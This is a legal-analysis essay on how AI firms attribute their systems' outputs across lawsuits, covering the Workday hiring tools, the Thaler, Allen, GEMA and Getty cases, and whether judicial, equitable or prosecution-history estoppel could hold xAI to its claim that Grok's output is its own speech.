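During the case, Workday began to market AI agents as something close to staff. In February 2025 it announced a system for managing them under the headline "The Next Generation of Workforce Management is Here". The system would let customers onboard agents, define their roles and responsibilities, and track what they cost and achieved, much as they do with employees. Workday now describes itself as a platform "for managing people, money, and agents". Its own Recruiter Agent looks for job candidates and recommends them.

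These announcements are weaker evidence against Workday than an older statement on its website, which Mobley quoted in his complaint. Mobley sued over screening tools that Workday was selling before it announced the new agents, and a company can put software on an organisation chart without claiming that the software makes the final decision. In the older statement, Workday advertised that its software could shorten hiring by automatically rejecting candidates or moving them forward. That statement describes the product in the lawsuit, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Workday only supplies a tool that employers use to make decisions.

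Workday's best reply is that employers choose how to set up the software and can overrule it, so "automatically" means only that the program applies the customer's choices. If the evidence confirms this, the tools will look more like Lin's spreadsheet, and Workday may not be an agent at all. A contract that says so can settle whether Workday or the employer pays, but it will not be enough to defeat Mobley's claim, because he never signed it, just as Benavides Leon never saw Tesla's manual. The court will have to examine what the software did with his applications, including the one rejected before two in the morning.

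## Copyright and patents: who made the output, and who copied

Tesla and Workday played down what their software did because people were suing them. Anyone who wants a copyright or a patent on something made with AI has a similar incentive. US law recognises only human authors and inventors, so the more an applicant credits to the machine, the less the applicant can own. Developers also call a model a tool when a copyright owner sues them over its output, but in that case they say the user was operating it.

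### Thaler's machines

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler spent years resisting that incentive. In 2019 he applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that Thaler described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine", named his Creativity Machine as its author and listed himself only as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeal court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025.

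The US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from a later case, summarises the appeal court's reasons. Several copyright rules make little sense for a machine. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a widow or child may exercise some of a dead author's rights, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. Thaler said he owned the picture as an employer owns what employees create, but the court held that a human must have made the work.

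Thaler also argued in court that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The judges refused to consider this argument because he had not made it before the Copyright Office. An ordinary procedural rule therefore stopped him from benefiting from describing one system as both an autonomous author and a tool in the same dispute. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear his case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling stands, but this does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

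Thaler also lost his patent cases. He named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. In 2022 the US appeal court that hears patent cases held that an inventor must be a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. It also rejected his argument that owning DABUS made him the owner of its inventions, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. Lord Kitchin remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to have made the same inventions himself, using DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

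The US Patent and Trademark Office now encourages applicants to describe AI as a tool. Its November 2025 guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. The test is whether a human *conceived* the invention, meaning formed a definite idea of the complete and working thing. Under the 2024 guidance it replaced, the test was whether a person contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. Examiners normally accept the inventors named on an application, so an applicant who says little about the AI may never have to explain what it did. The description can still matter after the patent is granted, because a limit related to estoppel prevents owners from freely reinterpreting a patent to recover what they gave up to get it.

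An Ohio bill would attribute assets generated by an AI system to the people or organisations responsible for the system, but federal law determines who can hold a copyright or patent.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen claimed from the start to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The picture won an art competition at a state fair in 2022, and that September he applied to register it with himself as sole author. His application did not mention AI. The Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used it and asked him how he had made the picture.

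Allen had used Midjourney, which turns written prompts into images. He would not reveal his prompts, but said he had entered at least 624. Midjourney produced a grid of four images for each. Allen picked one image, had Midjourney produce four variations, chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution. He compares this to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, arranged the costume and draperies, and planned the light and shade.

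The US Copyright Office sees Allen as more like a collector who commissions a painting, turns down several attempts and accepts one. It counts his persistence against him, reasoning that a person who controlled the picture would not have had to keep trying until Midjourney produced something acceptable. That argument is weak by itself, since photographers also take hundreds of frames and keep one. The Office has a better argument, which is that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. Allen could accept or reject each image, but he could not tell Midjourney to keep the figures and move the window.

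The Office admits in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who uses one to correct every part of a picture would have a much better claim to be its author.

Under the Office's current rules, people can register what they contributed to a work made with AI, but must disclaim any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. The Office says it has registered thousands of works created using AI and could probably have registered Allen's too. He refused to disclaim the underlying image, so the Office registered nothing. Both sides have asked the federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial, and it does not appear to have ruled yet.

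Under British law, a firm that calls its AI autonomous may still be able to claim copyright in the output. Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, notes that the author of a computer-generated work in the UK is whoever made the necessary arrangements for its creation. She thinks this could be the developer or the user, depending on how much control each had.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A user who is not the author of an output may still be the one who copied someone else's work. OpenAI argued in Munich that its users had done the copying, after GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued it because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of well-known German song lyrics when asked. The nine songwriters involved included Kristina Bach and Rolf Zuckowski (Euronews, 2025).

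OpenAI said that its models reflect what they have learned from all their training data and do not store particular songs. It argued that the user is responsible for the output because ChatGPT only produces text in response to a prompt. PwC's German summary says that OpenAI called the user the *Hersteller* of the output, which means both "maker" and "manufacturer". Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that OpenAI's fallback was to rely on copyright exceptions, mainly the one for text and data mining, which allows automated analysis of large collections of works.

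On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA on both the model and its output. It found that the model contained the lyrics in a form that counted as a copy. According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA could prove this without seeing inside the model, because if a simple prompt produces the lyrics, the court can compare them with the original and conclude that the model has memorised them. The data mining exception covered the copies OpenAI made in preparing the training material but not the training itself, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*.

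The court also held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. According to the court's press release, which appears in English in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, OpenAI chose the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' architecture and what they memorised. The users had typed only simple prompts.

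OpenAI's argument has some force, because a user who asks for the lyrics of a particular song wants a copy of them, and no new copy would be made without the request. But the protected words came from the model, not the user. The court emphasized that the prompts were simple, which leaves room for a different result when a user goes to great lengths to extract a text, or pastes in most of it and asks for the rest.

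Six months later the same court held Google responsible for an AI Overview because the text went beyond its sources, whereas OpenAI had lost because ChatGPT followed its sources too closely. In both cases the judges held the company that built and offered the system responsible, rather than the user.

GEMA did not win everything, because the court did not regard ChatGPT's garbled versions of lyrics as a serious intrusion on anyone's professional life, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, which does not appear to have ruled since. In July 2026 LG München I (2026) ordered the company behind a music-generating model, apparently Suno, to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth without permission. The order covers copying in the United States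 to train the model.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the GEMA judgment, a London court rejected a similar attempt to hold users responsible in a trade mark case. Getty Images licenses photographs and displays them online with a watermark, which it removes for paying customers. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes produced pictures with an imitation of that watermark.

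In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith did not decide who infringes copyright when a user asks for a protected picture, because Getty had dropped its copyright claim over the outputs shortly before the closing arguments. Getty dropped that claim because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. It also dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

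For its trade mark claim, Getty had to show that Stability itself had used the marks. Stability's barrister argued that every relevant action was the user's, and the company pointed to licence terms that made users wholly responsible for their images. Smith called the barrister's argument unsustainable. She accepted that Stable Diffusion could be described as a tool for generating images, but wrote that this "is not a complete description", because its training data indirectly controls much of what it does. The watermarks appeared because the model had learned from watermarked pictures, and Stability was responsible for that training. Stability would have had no less control even if a user had read and remembered the licence terms.

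Stability had weakened its own case by arguing that nobody would want a watermark, since it spoils the picture. Smith agreed and concluded that users could hardly be said to control when one appeared. *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the London law firm Bristows, calls her finding on responsibility perhaps the most interesting part of the trade mark ruling. Smith treated influence through training data as enough to make Stability responsible, whereas the Berlin court thought that Google had no decisive influence on what its AI Overviews said about perfumes.

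But Smith's reasoning does not cover every output, because she distinguished the watermarks from pornographic or violent images that a user deliberately requests. A person who asks ChatGPT for song lyrics also gets what he wanted, so the Munich court went further than she did by holding OpenAI responsible.

Getty won only part of its trade mark claim and lost its remaining copyright claim, that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its pictures, so the ruling conflicts less than it appears to with the Munich finding about memorised lyrics. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the Court of Appeal will hear the copyright point, but the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

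### Who makes the copy in American law

Many American courts apply a rule that suits developers better. They hold a company directly liable for copying only if it engaged in *volitional conduct*, an act by the company that directly causes the copy. The word "volitional" is misleading, because the rule concerns who did the copying and doesn't require an intent to infringe.

A federal appeal court in New York ruled in 2008 on Cablevision, a cable company whose customers could record programmes on machines in its data centre. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, even though Cablevision owned and ran the equipment. It compared the company to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. An AI developer can similarly argue that a user who types a prompt makes any resulting copy.

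An image generator differs from a photocopier in where the copied work comes from. A photocopier's customer supplies the book, but somebody who asks an image generator for Batman supplies only the name. In a 2014 dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, a case about television over the internet, Justice Scalia wrote that video-on-demand services respond automatically to their customers, as photocopiers do, but choose the content themselves. A developer that selects its training data looks more like the video service, although it does not offer users a catalogue of finished copies, and a dissent does not bind other courts.

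A lawsuit against Midjourney could test this. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the company in California over images generated from users' prompts, as Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes. The court does not appear to have decided who makes those copies. If it decides that users do, the studios could still argue that Midjourney contributed to their infringement. That has become harder to prove, at least against internet providers, since the Supreme Court limited their liability this year in a decision that Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) calls "major". Midjourney is a less sympathetic defendant than an internet provider, because a provider only carries what its customers send.

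In its brief against Allen, the Copyright Office argues that Midjourney, not its users, determines what an image looks like. The studios will probably like that argument, but it does not settle their case. A person who photocopies a novel copies it without writing any of it. Similarly, a user who asks for Batman may be responsible for choosing Batman without being the author of the pose or the background.

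### Who owns the output and who takes the blame

The user can therefore be blamed for an output but have no rights in it. This is roughly the reverse of the treatment Schneier accuses AI companies of seeking for themselves, but no single party has argued for both the blame and the lack of rights. The US government says that Allen did not make his picture. OpenAI said, in another country and about another product, that users make ChatGPT's output.

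The other parties do not contradict themselves across these cases either. Thaler and Allen claimed rights and nobody was suing them for copying, while OpenAI and Stability were defendants and did not claim copyright in the outputs. Allen has told a federal court that he controlled what Midjourney produced, and that argument would count against him if an artist sued him over the picture.

OpenAI's terms of use match its defence in Munich. The December 2024 version gives users whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, "if any", and makes them responsible for ensuring the output breaks no law. Cohen Ganot cites these terms as an example of AI companies choosing not to claim copyright in what their systems produce. On paper, the attribution is consistent, since the same person gets the output and is responsible for it.

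In practice the bargain favors OpenAI. In the United States, a user who only wrote a prompt probably gets no copyright, because OpenAI has none to hand over. The terms also forbid users to present output as human work. The user is still responsible for the output, and OpenAI keeps the subscription fee. OpenAI treats business customers better, and since 2023 has offered to defend them against copyright claims over outputs.

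Like a contract between Workday and an employer, the terms also do not bind an outsider such as GEMA.

A developer would have more trouble if it claimed its models' output as its own expression and then told a copyright court that users had made it. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because it had selected the data and trained a model on it, and xAI's complaint in Colorado called much the same choices expressive acts. A copyright owner suing xAI would have good reason to quote that complaint.

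### Linking authorship to liability

Cohen Ganot proposes that the law answer both questions with the same test. She argues that copyright and tort law both depend on control. An author controls how a work is created and how others may use it, and the person who controls something harmful is usually the one who should have prevented the harm. So whoever holds exclusive rights in a work should generally be liable for misconduct in it. She limits the proposal to scientific papers, where journals already link credit to responsibility. Many journals refuse to list AI systems as authors because a system cannot be held responsible for errors.

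Cohen Ganot suggests that if a model contributed substantially to research, the company or developer behind it should sometimes be a co-author and bear an author's liability, without being able to contract out of it. Her example is a study in which MIT researchers trained a model on about 39,000 compounds, then used it to screen 12 million others for ones that kill MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. She argues that the researchers are now responsible for predictions they did not fully control.

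The example does not fit Cohen Ganot's proposal very well, because by her own account the researchers trained the model. The leading guidelines for medical journals also require every author to approve the final version of a paper, and it is hard to see how an outside company could do that. She suggests that approval could be implicit, but this would weaken the link between authorship and responsibility that she wants to preserve.

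She expects critics to object that sharing authorship with AI companies would discourage researchers, and replies that it would give the companies a reason to pay for research. A bigger problem is that a company can decline the credit, and OpenAI already claims no rights in ChatGPT's output. If liability follows exclusive rights, a company can avoid it by giving up rights that are worth little. To prevent this, liability would have to follow control, as it did in Munich, even when the company wants no credit, and authorship would then add little to the test.

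### Treating human and machine contributions as equivalent

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) doubt that courts can always work out who controlled what. They argue that newer AI agents behave unpredictably, change as the user works with them and adapt to new situations. For example, a person might ask an agent for a report on the cost of preventing climate change, and the agent might, based on what it reads, write about the ethics of adapting to climate change instead. The user set the task, but nobody could say afterwards which parts of the report came from the user and which came from the agent.

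When reasonable record-keeping can't separate human and machine contributions, Mukherjee and Chang would have the law treat them alike in allocating rights and responsibility. They call this principle "functional equivalence", and it doesn't imply that the machine is morally equal to a person. The human who organised the work would own the copyright. The human who directed the research and put the invention into practice could be the inventor, even if the AI had the decisive idea. For harm, they would replace the search for a cause with strict or no-fault liability, which would fall on businesses or follow industry-specific rules.

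Mukherjee and Chang would not apply this to every AI product. They think the two roles remain clear with an ordinary image generator, because the person writes prompts and selects images while the machine generates them. The Copyright Office separates Allen's work from Midjourney's in much the same way, but gives the user less credit for control.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson, cited by Mukherjee and Chang, argue that AI cannot collaborate with anyone because it has no intentions of its own and remains a tool whose goals come from outside. Mukherjee and Chang respond with the example of the climate report, in which the agent chose its own intermediate goals. This example counters the claim that people decide everything important, but it does not show that the agent shares the user's purpose.

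The main objection to functional equivalence is that it gives people exclusive rights over things they did not create. A company could set thousands of agents to work on chemical compounds and patent whatever they found, even if no employee had an inventive idea, and everyone else would pay higher prices for the results. The proposal could also make attribution inconsistent by giving the benefits to one party and the burdens to another. A freelance designer who organised the work would own the copyright in it, while the business that supplied the agent might have to pay for the harm the agent caused. That may still be a sensible way to compensate victims, since the business is more likely to have insurance.

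## Estoppel: when a court can hold a firm to its earlier position

A copyright owner who sued xAI and quoted its Colorado complaint would want the judge to stop the company from denying what it had said there. Courts can sometimes do this through *estoppel*, a family of rules that stop a party from going back on an earlier position or statement. The rule about positions taken in court is *judicial estoppel*, and the leading American case on it is *New Hampshire v. Maine*, a dispute over a river boundary.

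### The middle of the Piscataqua

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), New Hampshire claimed the whole Piscataqua River up to the Maine shore, including Portsmouth Harbor and an island naval shipyard. King George II had fixed the boundary in 1740 at the "Middle of the River". In the 1970s, during a dispute about lobster fishing off the coast, the two states agreed that those words meant the middle of the main navigation channel. The Court approved their agreement in a consent decree, a judgment whose terms the parties propose. In the later case, New Hampshire argued that the same words put the boundary on Maine's bank.

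The Court dismissed the claim without deciding which state had the better historical argument. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg named three factors that usually matter. First, the later position must be clearly inconsistent with the earlier one. Second, courts ask whether the party persuaded a court to accept the earlier position, because if a second court then accepted the opposite, it would appear that one of the two had been misled. Third, they ask whether switching would give the party an unfair advantage or unfairly harm its opponent. Ginsburg added that these were not rigid requirements. The rule exists to protect the courts, and a judge has discretion over whether to use it.

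New Hampshire said that it had compromised in the 1970s. Ginsburg replied that the compromise had let it settle on terms it had described to the Court as "in the best interest of each State". New Hampshire also said that it had not researched the history properly, but the colonial records had been just as available then. Ginsburg accepted that an honest mistake can excuse a change of position. She distinguished cases in which essential facts or public policy had changed, because New Hampshire had changed only its interpretation.

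### Related rules

*Equitable estoppel* protects a person only if they reasonably relied on someone else's statement and suffered a loss as a result. Someone whom Grok defames has almost certainly never read xAI's court papers, so this rule would rarely help.

Some American states also recognise *quasi-estoppel*, which stops a party from accepting the benefit of one position and then taking an inconsistent one, if the switch would be unconscionable. It does not require reliance, and it is the closest of these rules to consistent attribution. But courts mostly apply it between people who have dealt with each other, for example when someone accepts payment under a contract and then denies that the contract is valid. xAI would have got its benefit from Colorado rather than from the person Grok defamed.

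English courts say that a party may not "approbate and reprobate", or take contradictory positions. In 1990 a judge applied this rule to two newspaper publishers that had each copied an exclusive interview from the other. One had won judgment over its own interview, so he did not let it defend its copying of its rival's. The rule worked well there because both claims were in one lawsuit and raised the same question. It is less useful when the earlier statement was made to somebody else. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that xAI, under its new name, filed its defence in November to a British lawmaker's lawsuit over fake images of her made with Grok. Even if that defence conflicts with the Colorado complaint, xAI made its Colorado argument to an American state, not to her.

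Many civil-law countries have a similar principle, *venire contra factum proprium* (going against one's own conduct). In Germany it is part of the general duty of good faith. German courts presume that people may change their minds, and they usually treat a change as abusive only if the other side had reason to rely on the earlier conduct. The publishers who sued Google in Munich had not relied on anything Google told a judge in Oklahoma in 2002, so the principle would not have stopped Google from describing its role differently in Germany.

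Judicial estoppel is more promising for people who were not involved in the earlier case. In *Judicial Estoppel and Inconsistent Positions of Law*, Davis (2003) surveyed federal appeal court decisions and found that most of the courts do not ask whether the person invoking the doctrine relied on the earlier position or had any connection with the earlier case.

### Applying the three factors to xAI

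Suppose that Grok falsely tells users that a restaurant owner in Oregon was convicted of fraud, and she sues xAI for defamation in a federal court there. By then xAI has won its Colorado case, in which it called Grok's output xAI's own expression. It now argues that Grok's answer about her was not xAI's statement.

xAI would first deny that the two positions conflict, and say that it had claimed only Grok's design as its expression. A studio can be the author of a video game without asserting everything the characters say when somebody plays it. The restaurant owner would reply that xAI also objected to being compelled to speak through Grok's output, which makes sense only if xAI is speaking when Grok answers. If the Colorado court had adopted that objection, the denial of authorship would be clearly inconsistent. If the court had protected only the design choices, a judge in Oregon might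 well find the two positions compatible.

The second factor, acceptance, depends on why xAI won. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI brought six constitutional claims. It could win because the law was too vague, or because it regulated too much business outside Colorado, without any court deciding whose speech Grok's answers are. Even a free-speech victory might not help the restaurant owner, because xAI also relied on its users' right to receive Grok's answers, and wrote that speech "need not be attributable to a speaker with First Amendment rights". If a court accepted only this listener's argument, xAI could still deny authorship in Oregon, which gives AI companies another reason to make the argument.

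The victory might not have to be final, though. Davis describes a bail commissioner who sued over his dismissal and asked a federal court to keep him in office until it decided the case. He argued that otherwise he could never recover his lost wages, because the Eleventh Amendment protects states from such claims. The court granted the temporary order, but he eventually lost the case. When he then claimed wages for five weeks he had spent out of office, arguing that the Eleventh Amendment did not bar the claim, the appeal court held him to his first argument. xAI is expected to ask for the same kind of temporary order in Colorado. If it gets one because a judge thinks Grok's output is probably xAI's own speech, the restaurant owner could cite the commissioner's case.

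The third factor would be the easiest for her to establish. xAI would have avoided the Colorado law by arguing that it was the speaker, and would now be denying it to try to avoid paying her.

Even then, the judge could refuse to apply estoppel. Davis also mentions a man who valued his "office equipment and patents" at $2,250 in his divorce and later sued Nike for millions of dollars over a patent. A federal court in Oregon let the suit continue, partly because the two positions did not directly contradict each other and partly because limiting him to $2,250 would have been too harsh.

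If the restaurant owner won the estoppel argument, xAI could no longer say that the statement was somebody else's, which would probably also defeat a defence under Section 230. To win her case, she would still have to prove that the statement was false, that xAI was at fault and that she was harmed. xAI could argue that it had taken reasonable care even if the statement was false.

### Changing the facts

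**xAI loses in Colorado.** Most courts would then let xAI change its position, because accepting the new one would not contradict the Colorado court. Davis found that a minority of courts had been willing to estop even an unsuccessful party if it was deliberately playing "fast and loose" with them, but the Supreme Court seemed to favour the majority view in *New Hampshire*.

xAI is currently free to change its position, because no court is known to have accepted its claim to be Grok's speaker. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March xAI failed to get a temporary order against a law on disclosing training data. No judge in Minnesota or Colorado has ruled on its speech argument. A judge did approve an order protecting xAI from enforcement in Colorado, but both sides had requested it, and the judge wrote that it would save costs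 and promote efficiency.

If xAI settles, whether a court can hold it to its earlier position may depend on which court hears the later case. The Supreme Court held New Hampshire to a position from an earlier settlement, but it had reviewed that settlement and endorsed its reading of the king's decree. Most settlements are private contracts that no judge reviews, and courts disagree about whether estoppel can follow from them. The federal appeal court in Chicago held in 1993 that a party who gets its opponent to surrender has prevailed just as surely as one who persuades a judge. Other courts require a judge to have accepted the position. Character Technologies, which settled with Megan Garcia on confidential terms, would be hard to estop under either view. Outsiders do not know which side gave way, and Judge Conway had declined to accept the company's speech argument.

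If the company's first statement was an advertisement, judicial estoppel does not apply, because the company never asked a court to accept it. A customer who bought a Tesla in reliance on its marketing might have an argument from equitable estoppel, but a pedestrian hit by the car would not.

**She sues a sister company.** Suppose the restaurant owner sues the company that runs X, where Grok posted the accusation. Estoppel normally binds the party that took the earlier position and anyone with a close enough legal link to that party, called *privity*. A federal appeal court applied it this way in a 2012 case about Marilyn Monroe. After she died in 1962, her executor told the Californian tax authorities that she had lived in New York, which saved her estate Californian inheritance tax. Decades later, the company that had inherited her rights argued that she had lived in California, because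 California lets heirs control the commercial use of a dead celebrity's image and New York did not. The court held the company to the executor's statement.

The Monroe company had taken over the estate's rights. X's operator could reply that it had taken over nothing from xAI and had never told a court anything about Grok. Common ownership would probably not be enough by itself. The restaurant owner would have a stronger argument if she could show that the operator had directed the Colorado lawsuit or shared in its benefits.

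**The model has changed.** xAI could say that its statements in Colorado concerned an earlier version of Grok. That argument would be weak if only the version had changed, because the company described its general way of building models and claimed *every* choice it makes in developing Grok. A change in who makes the choices would matter more. If a customer had retrained a copy of Grok on the customer's own documents and written its instructions, xAI could truthfully say that the answer no longer reflected xAI's values.

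### Facts and legal labels

The result may also depend on where the restaurant owner sues. When Davis compared the federal appeal courts in 2003, those based in New York and Richmond limited judicial estoppel to statements of fact, while those in Chicago and San Francisco also applied it to legal positions. Several others had not clearly decided. The appeal court that covers Colorado rejected the doctrine altogether until 2005, when it adopted it, but generally only for facts. The court hearing the later case decides whether to estop a party, so Colorado's rule would not matter in a later case in Oregon, where federal courts follow the San Francisco court. Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI in New York over sexualised deepfakes, could face the facts-only rule if a federal court hears her case.

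Courts are strict about facts because two contradictory accounts cannot both be true. In one of Davis's examples, a man pleaded guilty to maliciously attacking a police officer, received a lighter sentence, and then sued, claiming that the police had attacked him without provocation. But a statement such as "a state law may not regulate AI output in this way" is an opinion about the law, and lawyers may reasonably argue one side of an open legal question for one client and the other side for another.

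The claim that Grok's output is xAI's expression mixes law and fact, because it applies a legal category to facts about how xAI trains and instructs its model. Davis argues that judicial estoppel should cover positions like this but not positions of pure law. If a court barred a litigant from ever challenging a rule of law it once supported, everyone else could still challenge the rule, and the law would develop more slowly. These concerns are weaker when the position is about one company's own product.

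She also suggests it may be unfair to bind a party that could not have foreseen the later case. A factory that accepts blame for a bad smell in a $5,000 lawsuit may have had no reason to fight, and should not automatically lose when hundreds of people later say the fumes caused cancer. xAI could hardly make this argument, because people were already suing AI companies for defamation when it filed its complaint in April 2026.

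*New Hampshire* itself fits badly with a rule limited to facts. The Court estopped the state from changing its interpretation of four words in a royal decree, and interpreting a decree is at least partly a legal question. But Ginsburg did not discuss the distinction between fact and law, so courts that limit the doctrine to facts can say that she left the question open.

### Pleading both ways in one case

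American law lets a party contradict itself within a single lawsuit. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a party to plead as many claims or defences as it has "regardless of consistency", and state courts generally allow much the same. So xAI could tell the Oregon court that Grok's answer was not xAI's statement and that, if it was, it was a protected opinion. OpenAI was also free to plead both Section 230 and the First Amendment in the Raine case, even though the first defence works best if ChatGPT's replies come from someone other than OpenAI.

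Defendants may plead inconsistent defences because, at the start of a case, they may not know what the evidence will show or which legal theory the judge will accept. If a defendant had to choose one defence immediately, a wrong guess by its lawyers could lose it a case it should have won. Lawyers must still have a reasonable basis for each version, so they may not plead facts they know to be false.

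Pleading both ways becomes harder to defend once a court has accepted one version. If a judge dismissed half of a claim because ChatGPT's replies were other people's information, OpenAI could not safely defend the other half by calling the same replies its own speech. The description of judicial estoppel that the Supreme Court quoted in *New Hampshire* covers different phases of a single case. The rule therefore applies after a firm has benefited from its first position, whereas Schneier's criticism of OpenAI's answer concerns an earlier stage, when the law deliberately tolerates inconsistency.

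### Using a firm's words as evidence

A claimant who cannot prove estoppel can still show the jury what the company said. American evidence law lets a party use its opponent's own statements, including those of the opponent's employees about their work. This applies even if the company lost the earlier case or made the statement out of court. The Benavides Leon family used Tesla's videos in this way. The company may explain or contradict its statements, and the jury decides how much weight to give them.

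xAI's complaint contains several passages that the restaurant owner would like to read out. The company described Grok as a model that prioritises "rigorous empirical accuracy". It also wrote that a conversation with Grok is indistinguishable in form and function from ordinary human dialogue, and that Grok replies as a knowledgeable person would. If xAI told the Oregon jury that sensible people know not to take a chatbot's answers as fact, these sentences would be more damaging than any argument about the First Amendment. She might not get everything in. Some judges exclude claims that a party pleaded only as alternatives, because otherwise Rule 8 would become a trap, and a lawyer's legal argument is usually not evidence of anything.

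A *formal admission* is stronger but narrower. If xAI conceded in its answer to the restaurant owner's complaint that it had published Grok's statement, the concession would normally settle the point for that case. Another claimant could not rely on it in the same way. Under federal rules, if a party admits something in response to a formal request from its opponent, nobody can use that admission against it in another proceeding.

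It is less clear whether a chatbot's words count as its maker's statements. The question arises in Robby Starbuck's suit because he relies on the output of Google's chatbot about its own bias. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's novel theory for proving "actual malice", which means that a defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If software cannot be an agent, Starbuck has to treat the chatbot's words as Google's own to use them as Google's admission. Even if a judge agreed, the evidence would be weak, because a chatbot that generates false claims about Starbuck can also generate false claims about its own training.

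### How patent law does it

For more than a century, patent law has had a rule close to the one critics of AI companies want. An inventor applying for a patent writes *claims*, sentences that define what nobody else may make or sell. An examiner often replies that a claim is too broad because it covers something that already exists. The inventor then narrows the claim or explains why it does not cover the older product. This exchange goes into a public file. If the inventor later sues a competitor, a court will not let the inventor read the claim more broadly than the file allows. American judges often say that a patent is not a "nose of wax" that its owner can twist one way to get the patent and another way to prove infringement.

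The rule is called *prosecution history estoppel*, because patent lawyers call the application process "prosecution". It matters most when a competitor's product falls outside the literal words of a claim but does much the same thing. Courts can treat such a product as an *equivalent* that infringes anyway. In *Festo v. Shoketsu* (2002), the Supreme Court considered how far the estoppel limits this. Festo had amended its patents on a magnetic device for moving objects to require two sealing rings and a magnetisable sleeve. A competitor used one ring and a sleeve that could not be magnetised. The Court held that an inventor who narrows a claim to get a patent is presumed to give up everything between the old wording and the new. The inventor can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that nobody could have foreseen the competitor's version at the time of the amendment.

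This solves several problems the restaurant owner faces. The competitor doesn't have to prove that it read or relied on the file, and nobody has to work out whether an earlier judge accepted the inventor's argument. The exception for unforeseeable products also addresses Davis's worry about unfair surprise.

But patent law can be this strict because the same words determine both what the inventor owns and what the competitor did wrong. An inventor also has to apply for a patent, so the government can insist on a written description first. A company doesn't have to apply for freedom of speech, so Colorado could not have made xAI file a binding account of who speaks through Grok before it could invoke the First Amendment. The patent model would work better for benefits that a firm must apply for, such as a copyright registration or permission to sell a product.

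### One thing can be speech and a product

The patent comparison also raises the firms' best objection to estoppel, which is that legal categories serve different purposes, so a thing can fit a category for one purpose and not for another. Classifying something as "speech" limits how the government may restrict it, while classifying it as a "product" helps decide who pays for an injury. A company that says its AI is speech but not a product may be wrong about one of them, but it has not necessarily contradicted itself.

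The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems* (1999), one of the cases Davis discusses. Carolyn Cleveland lost her job after a stroke and obtained disability benefits by stating she was unable to work. She then sued her former employer for discrimination, saying she could have done the job with reasonable adjustments. The Court let her case continue because the benefits agency does not consider whether an employer could make adjustments, so both statements could be true. But the Court required her to explain the apparent contradiction, and a claimant who could not do so would lose.

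That is probably a better rule for AI companies than automatic estoppel. A judge would ask xAI to explain how Grok's output could be xAI's expression in Colorado and somebody else's in Oregon. It might be enough for xAI to say that it had claimed the design as its expression, not each answer, depending on what it had argued. Saying that the chatbot acted by itself would not be enough, because that does not explain how the earlier claim could also be true.

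American cases about aeronautical charts support the objection, but they also show why it does not help the firms much. Jeppesen, a publisher, turned the government's written landing procedures into charts for pilots. In 1964 an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The numbers on Jeppesen's chart were correct, but two drawings side by side seemed to be on the same scale, although one covered three miles and the other fifteen. In 1981 a federal appeal court upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product. A government that banned charts because it disliked their content would surely face a First Amendment challenge. But the court could apply product liability without deciding that charts had no protection as speech.

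In a second case, in 1985, Jeppesen had accurately depicted a dangerous government procedure. It argued, much as Google has about AI Overviews, that the information came from someone else. But the same appeal court held Jeppesen liable because the company had turned the text into something new and sold it as complete.

The charts weaken Character Technologies' argument that product liability does not apply to "intangible content and ideas". If one thing can be both speech and a product, a company cannot escape liability for a defective product just by showing that it is also speech. A claimant then doesn't need estoppel, because she can accept everything the company says about the First Amendment and still go on to prove the defect.

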